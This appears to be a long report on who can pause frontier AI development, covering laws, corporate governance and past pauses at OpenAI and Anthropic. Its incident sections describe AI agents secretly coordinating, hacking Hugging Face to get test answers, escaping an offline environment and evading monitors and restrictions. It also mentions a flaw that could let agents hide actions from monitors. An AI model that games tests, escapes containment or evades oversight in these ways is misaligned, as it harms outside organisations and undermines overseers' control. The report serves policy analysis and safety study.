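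The same goes for Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, which could grow longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Two days after the announcement, Anthropic still listed the July text as the current version of its policy. The company can therefore drop its most specific limit on recursive self-improvement without amending its framework.

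In August, Mowshowitz predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a company whose model crossed a threshold harmlessly would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expected companies to be cautious with an obviously dangerous model, even if it had crossed no threshold. The Mythos decision fits the second prediction. The first has done less well so far, because Anthropic declared the threshold met when it could have kept arguing about whether it had reached a factor of 2. But Anthropic had little reason to resist, since meeting the threshold did not force it to stop.

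### What the law adds

GovAI says company frameworks provided a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. These laws make it harder for a company to ignore its published rules, but they let the company decide most of what those rules contain.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies in full to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

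SB 53 doesn't set a level of risk at which a developer has to stop. A company could delete its promise to pause and still comply, as long as it published an explanation. But the law prohibits the company from breaking the promise while it remains in the framework that the law requires it to publish.

The legally enforceable document isn't always the company's best-known safety framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules. It said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also uses separate compliance documents for laws such as SB 53. To find out whether a promise is enforceable, readers have to check whether the company repeated it in the compliance document.

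The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring a stop than any other current law or official code. A company that signs the safety chapter must define levels of risk in advance, say which ones it would accept, and continue developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. The company proposes the definition of "acceptable", but the European Commission can challenge it, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the AI Act.

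Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The Act still requires companies that don't sign to assess and reduce serious risks from their most capable models, but they can propose their own way of doing it.

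## Who inside a company can order a stop?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive can usually halt work on a model. It is much less clear who could stop a training run that the chief executive wanted to continue. The board of directors has the formal power to stop it, because it can replace the chief executive, but whether it would use that power depends largely on who chooses the board.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who could overrule the chief executive |
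|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of seven and the founders choose three | The board |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, chooses all of them | The board, and for releases also the foundation's safety committee |
| Google DeepMind | Shareholders of its parent, Alphabet, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes | Alphabet's management and board |
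| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with roughly 60% of the votes | The board, but he can vote its members out |
| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk, with a majority of the votes in its parent, SpaceX | The board, but he can vote its members out |

Zuckerberg and Musk each run a company and control the vote that chooses its board. If Zuckerberg decided that superintelligence was too dangerous, he could cancel Meta's project without fear of losing his job, even if investors were angry. He could also replace his directors if they opposed a project he wanted to continue.

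Google DeepMind's leaders can hold a model back, but Alphabet, the lab's parent company, can overrule them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned down several years of requests from the lab for a more independent legal structure. However, Alphabet earns enough from advertising that it could afford a long delay if its management wanted one.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects alongside shareholders' profits. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report of a TechCrunch article, this status protects directors from investor lawsuits when they put safety ahead of shareholder value. The status allows the board to stop a project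 but doesn't require it to.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make the company's board take its public purpose seriously. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who hold a special class of share and have no financial interest in the company. When Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, the trust kept the right to elect four of the seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that trustees choose their successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely.

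Anthropic's trust can elect and remove directors and advise the company. *Form S-1* (2026), Anthropic's registration filing for the listing, makes clear that the trust has no vote on general shareholder business. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic also explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. So the trust can't order anyone to stop a training run.

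The trustees don't work at the company, so they would have to learn about a run before they could decide it was too dangerous. If they decided that and Amodei disagreed, they could press for action from the directors they had elected, and replace any who refused. Those directors could instruct Amodei to stop, and dismiss him if he wouldn't. This might take weeks, and the run could finish in that time.

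The trust also lacks full control over one of the four seats that make up its majority on Anthropic's seven-member board. When the trust fills that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of employees, 凤凰网 reports. According to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. In a serious dispute, the founders would control three seats, the trust would control three, and the employees could decide who got the seventh.

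In late October, one of the trust's seats on the board was empty, as loops (2026) had noted earlier that month in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The directors the trust had elected therefore held only three of the six filled seats. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie.

Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a good-governance body than an AI safety one. Its four trustees in October were Neil Shah, who works in global health, the security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. None is known mainly for work on AI safety. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the head of a drug company and a former White House official, who would depend on Anthropic's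 staff to tell them what a model could do.

Critics have long worried that investors could abolish Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule it under rules Anthropic had not published, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. Days before the October filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

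The listing further weakened outside investors. A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, although Amodei owns only about 2% of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Anthropic warns that people who buy its ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the special share lasts until the founders' company has had fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days.

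This arrangement protects the founders very well from investors who want them to go faster. The trust has never publicly opposed the founders, so it's much less clear that the arrangement would protect the public if they themselves wanted to go too fast.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a profit-seeking subsidiary, and neither investors nor staff had a vote on its board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman was back four days later and that most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

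Microsoft and OpenAI's employees could put pressure on the board without showing that it lacked the power to dismiss Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered him a job and said it would hire anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal and later founded Safe Superintelligence, signed it too. The employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

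According to the employees' letter, the directors had said that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That could be true, since the mission is to benefit humanity, but destroying the company would not have stopped its research. The researchers would have carried on at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's directors had no authority, and once that became clear, the board had little left to bargain with.

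A board can stop a project against the chief executive's wishes only if enough of the staff accept the decision or have nowhere else to continue the work. The second condition is hard to meet because several rich companies want to hire the same people.

The 2023 crisis was an imperfect test of a safety stop, however, because the directors gave the public almost no evidence for their decision, and the independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety or the pace of development. Staff might have reacted differently if the board had shown them a model sabotaging its own monitors and asked for a six-week delay. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and a board that learns about products this way would struggle to produce evidence of sabotage in time.

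### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI replaced most of its board in 2023 and its whole corporate structure in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and kept the power to appoint and remove all its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to be satisfied that the change was fair to the charity, attached several conditions:

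- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards, and can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would permit it.
- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

These conditions are stronger than anything in OpenAI's safety framework because state officials can enforce them. The committee can also block a model without first replacing anyone, so its power is more direct than that of Anthropic's trust.

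But the attorneys general were clearest about the power over releases, and the Hugging Face break-in came from an internal test. The foundation would probably still need the company's board to stop training that the chief executive wanted. When the new structure took effect, every foundation director also sat on the company's board, except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter.

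The conditions may not last either. One critic told Fortune in June that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to sell shares at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify their agreement.

Staff can still put pressure on the company by leaving. If 90% of OpenAI's researchers threatened to resign over a halted release, the committee would face the same problem as the directors who fired Sam Altman in 2023. Anthropic goes further and gives employees a formal vote in some disputes over the designated seat. That may be sensible, since a board that ignores its staff can lose them, but it could also give the deciding vote to people whose wealth depends on the company's growth.

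### Bills that come due during a pause

Anthropic's investors can't outvote its founders, but the company still has to pay its suppliers. In an early November 2026 filing, it disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Zinner found that about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 30. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. At that rate, it would take in about $67 billion over a year, slightly less than the payments due.

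Anthropic could still afford to pause. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the listing, and Zinner reports that the share sales brought in about $117 billion more. The total is about three and a half times the payments due in those twelve months. Customers could also keep paying for existing models during a pause in training, and Anthropic could use some of the idle chips to serve them or to do safety research.

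The commitments make it much harder for Anthropic to stop growing. It orders computing capacity well before it expects to use it, so its plans assume that future models will earn far more than present ones. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the $895 billion in commitments would equal more than 13 years of revenue. A six-week delay would make little difference, but staying at today's level of capability for several years could ruin the company.

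Seven companies bought Anthropic shares privately alongside its listing, and five of them already sell it chips or computing capacity. These shares carry no general vote, but separate contracts set the conditions under which Anthropic can draw on suppliers' financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner adds that these rights don't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

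Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model, which is some evidence that a company with public shareholders can still show restraint. But BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic to impose waiting period on AI self-improvement* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the company's new 14-day wait before using a model to improve its successors is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei had recommended. The report links the shorter wait to investor pressure. Fear of falling behind rivals would explain it at least as well, since the founders can win a shareholder vote on their own.

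Pressure from investors and pressure from competitors are hard to separate, because investors are paying for a company that keeps up with its rivals. In Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. If he's right, a long stop would mean abandoning the plan investors relied on when they bought their shares.

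OpenAI, by contrast, said in June that it had submitted a confidential filing but that "it may be a while" before it sold shares, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In September it decided not to go public in 2026, and Altman tied the decision to safety work. The argument is reasonable, because a private company doesn't have to explain a training pause to thousands of shareholders or risk an immediate fall in its share price. OpenAI paused training that month.

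It is hard to know how much safety influenced OpenAI's decision to put off its listing, since companies delay listings for many reasons, including price. The decision gave Altman more freedom to slow down, but he could also use it to speed up, and OpenAI still has private investors who want a return.

### What employees can do

The 2023 revolt restored a chief executive, but in 2026 many employees used their influence to ask for slower progress. In late July, more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei was one of them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

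The petition had more signatures than the OpenAI letter of 2023 but much less effect on any one company. The letter's signers all worked for OpenAI and threatened to leave if it didn't meet their one demand, while the petition's signers came from many companies, addressed the government and threatened nothing. Amodei's signature helped make the request respectable, but it also shows that the petition put little pressure on him. The petition probably did more to show politicians that many people building AI wanted rules, which the companies' lobbyists would now find harder to deny.

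Jacob Coxon, 27, left the industry after three years of pretraining models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on September 8, accusing them of "gambling with our lives". More than a million people viewed his post, and Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, publicly agreed that a slowdown was needed. Within days, Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). Amodei published his call for pacing on September 12.

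Anthropic had raised the possibility of a voluntary slowdown in June, Altman had done so in July, and Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months", so the two statements can't simply be credited to Coxon. His resignation may have affected their timing, and it certainly drew attention to the issue. There is no public evidence that it stopped a training run, and a large company can replace one researcher. This doesn't settle the moral question of whether people in his position ought to resign anyway.

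Coxon could at least criticise both companies by name, which some employees who left earlier could not do safely. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After Vox exposed the practice, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from most of these promises.

Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In 2024, Habryka wrote in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* that the company had offered at least one employee money to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that Anthropic had never tied such agreements to shares already earned, was removing them from its standard contracts, and would not enforce them against anyone with safety concerns. He described some earlier agreements as "unclear" about secrecy. A former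 employee answered that his had been explicit, and Anthropic later released him from it.

Of these episodes, the argument over non-disparagement produced the most definite change. Critics named a specific practice, the companies could end it easily, and keeping it would have embarrassed them. A company gives up far more by slowing down than by deleting a contract clause.

Staff who want to raise a concern without resigning need someone independent to receive it. In 2024, Anthropic had an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its safety framework. Reports went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, McCandlish. Staff who didn't trust him could go to the board, where Daniela Amodei handled reports. Another participant in the discussion on Habryka's page asked for a director who wasn't an Amodei to handle these reports instead. An Anthropic employee thought this was reasonable and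 said he would suggest it.

California's SB 53 has since required large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and to update anyone who makes a report on the investigation. It also bars them from punishing covered employees who warn the authorities, or suitable people inside the company, of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. In the European Union, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026.

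SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify, and the law wouldn't cover a post on X in any case. A safety researcher who does qualify can tell California's attorney general about a dangerous training run without losing her job. The attorney general can seek a fine if the company has broken the law, but SB 53 doesn't let him order the company to stop the run.

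## When have companies paused, and what changed?

Companies chose when to start and end the best-known pauses in AI development, and no regulator ordered any of them. Until 2026, nearly all of these pauses delayed the release of a finished model. That summer, OpenAI went further and stopped training some of its newest models, then did so again about two months later.

### Holding back a finished model

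OpenAI set the pattern for later pauses in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that could continue a one-line prompt into a passable news story. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released a version less than a tenth of the size and continued its research. Over the following months it released larger versions while looking for signs of misuse, but it never set a test that the full model had to pass before release. It released the full model in November, after finding little sign of misuse.

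Many people concluded that the worry about GPT-2 had been silly. In 2025, OpenAI's former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, accused the company of "rewriting history" about the episode. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought OpenAI's new account of its approach to safety favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He seems right about the risk of judging the decision in hindsight. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but nobody could be sure of that in February 2019, and nine months was a reasonably short time to wait to find out.

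Anthropic first delayed a release in 2022. Time magazine later reported that the company finished training a chatbot that summer and held it back for further safety testing, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race started anyway. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023. This is probably the clearest case of a rival gaining from a company's restraint, although OpenAI may not have known that Anthropic was holding back a chatbot.

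In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The labs were to spend the time agreeing on safety rules that independent experts would audit. Outsiders were supposed to be able to verify the pause, but the letter included no method for doing so. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk. No major developer paused in response, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, before the six months were up.

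In July 2025, OpenAI delayed releasing a model whose weights it planned to publish. Altman said the company needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and did not know how long this would take, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). Nothing had gone wrong, but a company cannot recall weights once it has published them, so it made sense to test for dangers first. OpenAI trained a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible, concluded that even this copy fell short of its High threshold, and released the model about three weeks late.

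Anthropic's April 2026 release of Claude Mythos was restricted more than delayed. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic first offered it only to about a dozen large partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use it for defensive security work, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. General release followed in June. The restriction gave defenders a head start and also introduced Anthropic's best model to some of the world's largest buyers of AI, so it probably cost the company less than a plain delay would have. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that by August OpenAI was also releasing models to selected partners first.

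### The attack on Hugging Face

The problem that led to OpenAI's first training pause had been growing for two months before anyone in charge understood it. Starting in May, agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to leave each other messages. METR (2026), which investigated with the nonprofit Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

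The agents were stuck on a hacking test and went looking for the answers on other companies' systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have counted. They kept attacking because they had misunderstood how OpenAI graded the test, and the attack did not improve their scores.

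OpenAI missed two chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams noticed some of their messages and some forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team repaired it and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests, but the people leading the repair didn't know that agents had been working together. Within days the agents had rebuilt their message board and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity on July 19, and the company connected it to the break-in the next day.

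OpenAI then immediately halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, though it soon restored a more limited way of running code. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was still on hold on August 26. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on products for customers continued, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

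Sources disagree about when OpenAI's two-week pause began. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) puts the start in late July. *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI "would pause" some training, as if the pause had not yet begun. Late July fits the evidence better, because OpenAI's own post that day described the pause in the past tense. If it was over by then, it must have begun by August 4, and OpenAI discovered the attack only on July 19 and 20. In August, OpenAI announced the pause and separately suspended some of its work on Astra, which was not involved in the attack.

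Senator Bernie Sanders threatened OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with Senate action if they didn't act, and TechSpot (2026) wondered how much this had influenced the slowdown. Sanders posted his threat on August 10, too late to have caused the two-week pause, but it could still have made OpenAI more eager to announce the pause.

Individual research projects at OpenAI could restart once they met stricter security rules. The largest run had to wait for "more evidence of alignment", but the company did not say how much evidence would be enough. Mia Glaese, who leads its safety and alignment work, said in August that "we are very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

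After the attack, OpenAI began monitoring much more of what its models did. It had previously monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not the hacking tests. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. OpenAI estimates that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. It also began rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is impossible, and set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

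Forlini calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. The company had made a smaller pause shortly before, suspending internal use of a model that had evaded some of its restrictions. It then built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately, as IT Brief New Zealand describes, and restored limited access. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing and for disclosing the problem in detail, but objected that it was guarding against the model's behaviour without correcting the tendency that caused it. The same objection applies to what happened in September.

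### The escape of September 20

On September 20, an agent that OpenAI was testing on an information-search task got out of an environment that was supposed to be offline and sent queries to a public chatbot. Compared with the attack on Hugging Face, this was minor. It mattered because it happened a month after OpenAI had announced its new safeguards, which Kahn reasonably took as a sign that they were insufficient. (A Reuters story in KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the escape to September 2, apparently by mistake.)

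The new monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. In July, the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about a week before OpenAI noticed. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). If the alert was serious enough for OpenAI's 30-minute rule to apply, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

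OpenAI disclosed the escape and announced the pause on September 25. This pause was broader than the first because it covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools, though customers could still use its products. OpenAI set itself the conditions of confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming before it resumed. These conditions were more specific than the August ones, but OpenAI still judged whether it had met them.

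Training resumed on October 1, six days after the announcement and eleven days after the escape. The public learned of this only on October 23, when OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so anyone who doubted the evidence for resuming could not object until three weeks after training had restarted.

The evidence came mostly from OpenAI's own models. The company had teams of agents try to break out of the training environment. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service still connected to the internet, which gave them limited access to it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's. OpenAI then patched the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. The test was useful because it exposed all these weaknesses, which the August repairs should have fixed.

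OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and says it will continue to do so until its safeguards are good enough to restore access. It also abandoned the training run that produced the escaping model and planned a new one with improvements to alignment. That partly answers Mowshowitz's objection. Still, searching for ways out of a training environment provides very little information about whether a model would try to escape, though it can show that the model would have trouble doing so.

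On September 28, while training was still paused, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still preparing the framework for such documents at the time, and it resumed its own run three days later.

No outsider had confirmed that the repairs worked. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

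### Forecasts and incidents

Companies have acted on forecasts of danger several times, but mainly by delaying a release.

| Case | What prompted it | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Forecast of misuse | Release of the full model | Nine months |
| Anthropic's chatbot, 2022 | Forecast of a race | Release | More than six months |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Precaution | Release | About three weeks |
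| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Hacking ability found in tests | General release | About two months from its unveiling |
| Astra, August 2026 | Hacking ability found in tests | Internal work below the new security standard | Over a week for some of it |
| OpenAI's first training pause, July 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face, plus concern about Astra | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
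| OpenAI's second training pause, September 2026 | Escape from a test | Training, evaluations and use with tools | Eleven days at most |

Astra is the main exception, because OpenAI suspended part of its development before the model had done any harm. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. The forecast of cyber risks changed how OpenAI worked on Astra, but the company said from the start that it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

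Incidents led to the broader stops, probably because they are harder to dispute than forecasts. A manager who wants to halt training over a forecast has to persuade colleagues who may interpret the same test results differently, but nobody at OpenAI could deny that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Waiting for an incident is risky because the company and everyone else might not survive it.

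### What the pauses cost

Anthropic did not immediately follow OpenAI in pausing. On August 14, it said that it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios thought the disagreement might put the two companies on different release schedules. By September 2, however, Fortune (2026) referred to "recent training pauses" at both. Some people in the industry credited the employees' letter of late July, which both companies had endorsed within hours. Anthropic also had its own reasons to pause, because it had discovered that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests.

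There is no good evidence that a rival used either of OpenAI's pauses to overtake it. The pauses lasted at most 25 days in total, a little over a quarter of a three-month lead, and the time lost was probably less because much of the company's research never stopped. In early September, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The summer's restrictions did not prevent that result, whenever OpenAI trained the model.

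The money involved was also modest by OpenAI's standards. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. If OpenAI spends $5–6 billion a year on experiments, as Patel said it reportedly did, $15 million is about one day of that spending. Delaying research and moving staff to security work probably cost more, and the extra monitoring is a permanent expense.

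The pause may also have helped OpenAI keep researchers. Its head of safety systems and several other senior people concerned with safety and ethics had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. He expected the length of future pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

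OpenAI's failure to stop sooner also harmed other organisations. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 of them about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Hugging Face, one of the first to find out, had detected the intrusion and disclosed it publicly several days before OpenAI realised where it came from.

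## What would slowing down without stopping involve?

A company that paces its work would slow down before anything went wrong, while still building stronger models. OpenAI, by contrast, stopped training only after its agents had broken into other people's computers. Dario Amodei described how pacing might work in two essays published eleven weeks apart in the autumn of 2026.

### Why slow down now?

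Amodei judges any proposed slowdown by what people would do with the extra time. He thinks they would have wasted it in 2023, because looking for dangerous tendencies in the weak models of that time would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria".

Two developments in 2026 changed Amodei's mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. The attack did little damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

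Amodei is probably right that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little about how agents misbehave. But governments could have used the time to pass laws and companies could have used it to tighten their security, both of which he now considers urgent.

His September plan has three steps. Each frontier company would bring in outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take the first step alone and committed to doing so. The other two steps require rivals or governments to take part.

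Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who works on Claude's character, gives a more general argument for slowing down. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, writes for himself and not for Anthropic. He thinks safe development depends on three abilities:

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be.
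- Capability restraint is the ability to steer development, or hold it back, when safety requires it.

Each of these is much less useful without the others. A developer that could slow down easily but evaluated risk poorly wouldn't know when to slow down. If it evaluated risk well but couldn't slow down, it would recognize the danger without being able to respond.

Carlsmith argues for restraint because safety progress takes time. At every stage, developers need enough time to make sure that the next stage's systems won't destroy humanity. Handing alignment research to AIs speeds it up, but the AIs doing it need time too. Carlsmith says that opposing any slowdown, while accepting that it might be the only way for humanity to survive, amounts to "our plan is to die".

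He is more confident that people should be able to slow down than he is that any particular scheme would work. Governments can restrict computing power fairly easily because the chips come from a very specific supply chain. Better algorithms are much harder to restrict, and they allow any chips that escape the restrictions to do more.

Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves each step once it is safe enough. Countries would find it difficult to run a shared approval system without seeing one another's secrets. This is a serious problem for pacing, which needs a green light for every new model. Carlsmith also worries that restraint could concentrate power, let authoritarian states gain ground, or build up an "overhang" of progress that then reaches society all at once.

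### Five principles for a law

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles and described the mostly voluntary steps Anthropic had already taken on them.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now | Does anything bind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes regular risk reports | Partly, through laws such as California's SB 53 |
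| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or by outsiders whom it licenses | Works with evaluators it has chosen | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access at every frontier company | Gives this access to METR | No |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help to improve its successors | Waits 14 days, as an experiment | No |
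| Pacing the frontier | A block on models that reach set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety | Put off its next pretraining run | Partly, through the EU's code of practice, though Anthropic proposes what counts as acceptable risk |

Amodei would also let the government stop a company from releasing a model, or from training or using it internally, if doing so posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Officials would have to follow a defined process so they couldn't decide arbitrarily or in secret. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) expects many disputed decisions because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still supports giving the government this power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

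Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the federal law would mainly set a minimum standard, and states could go further in most areas. Obeying it would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it had carelessly caused. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with Amodei on both points. He adds that the threat of lawsuits can't keep AI safe by itself, because it doesn't give companies the right incentives.

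### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside testers often got a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't judge from the model alone. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit from this argument, but the Hugging Face break-in supports it because no test of a finished model could have caught the break-in.

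Embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and use it, and talk to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). They check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, look for blind spots and report incidents. They are essential to pacing because a rival or regulator has no other good way to know that a company isn't secretly using its newest model to build the next one.

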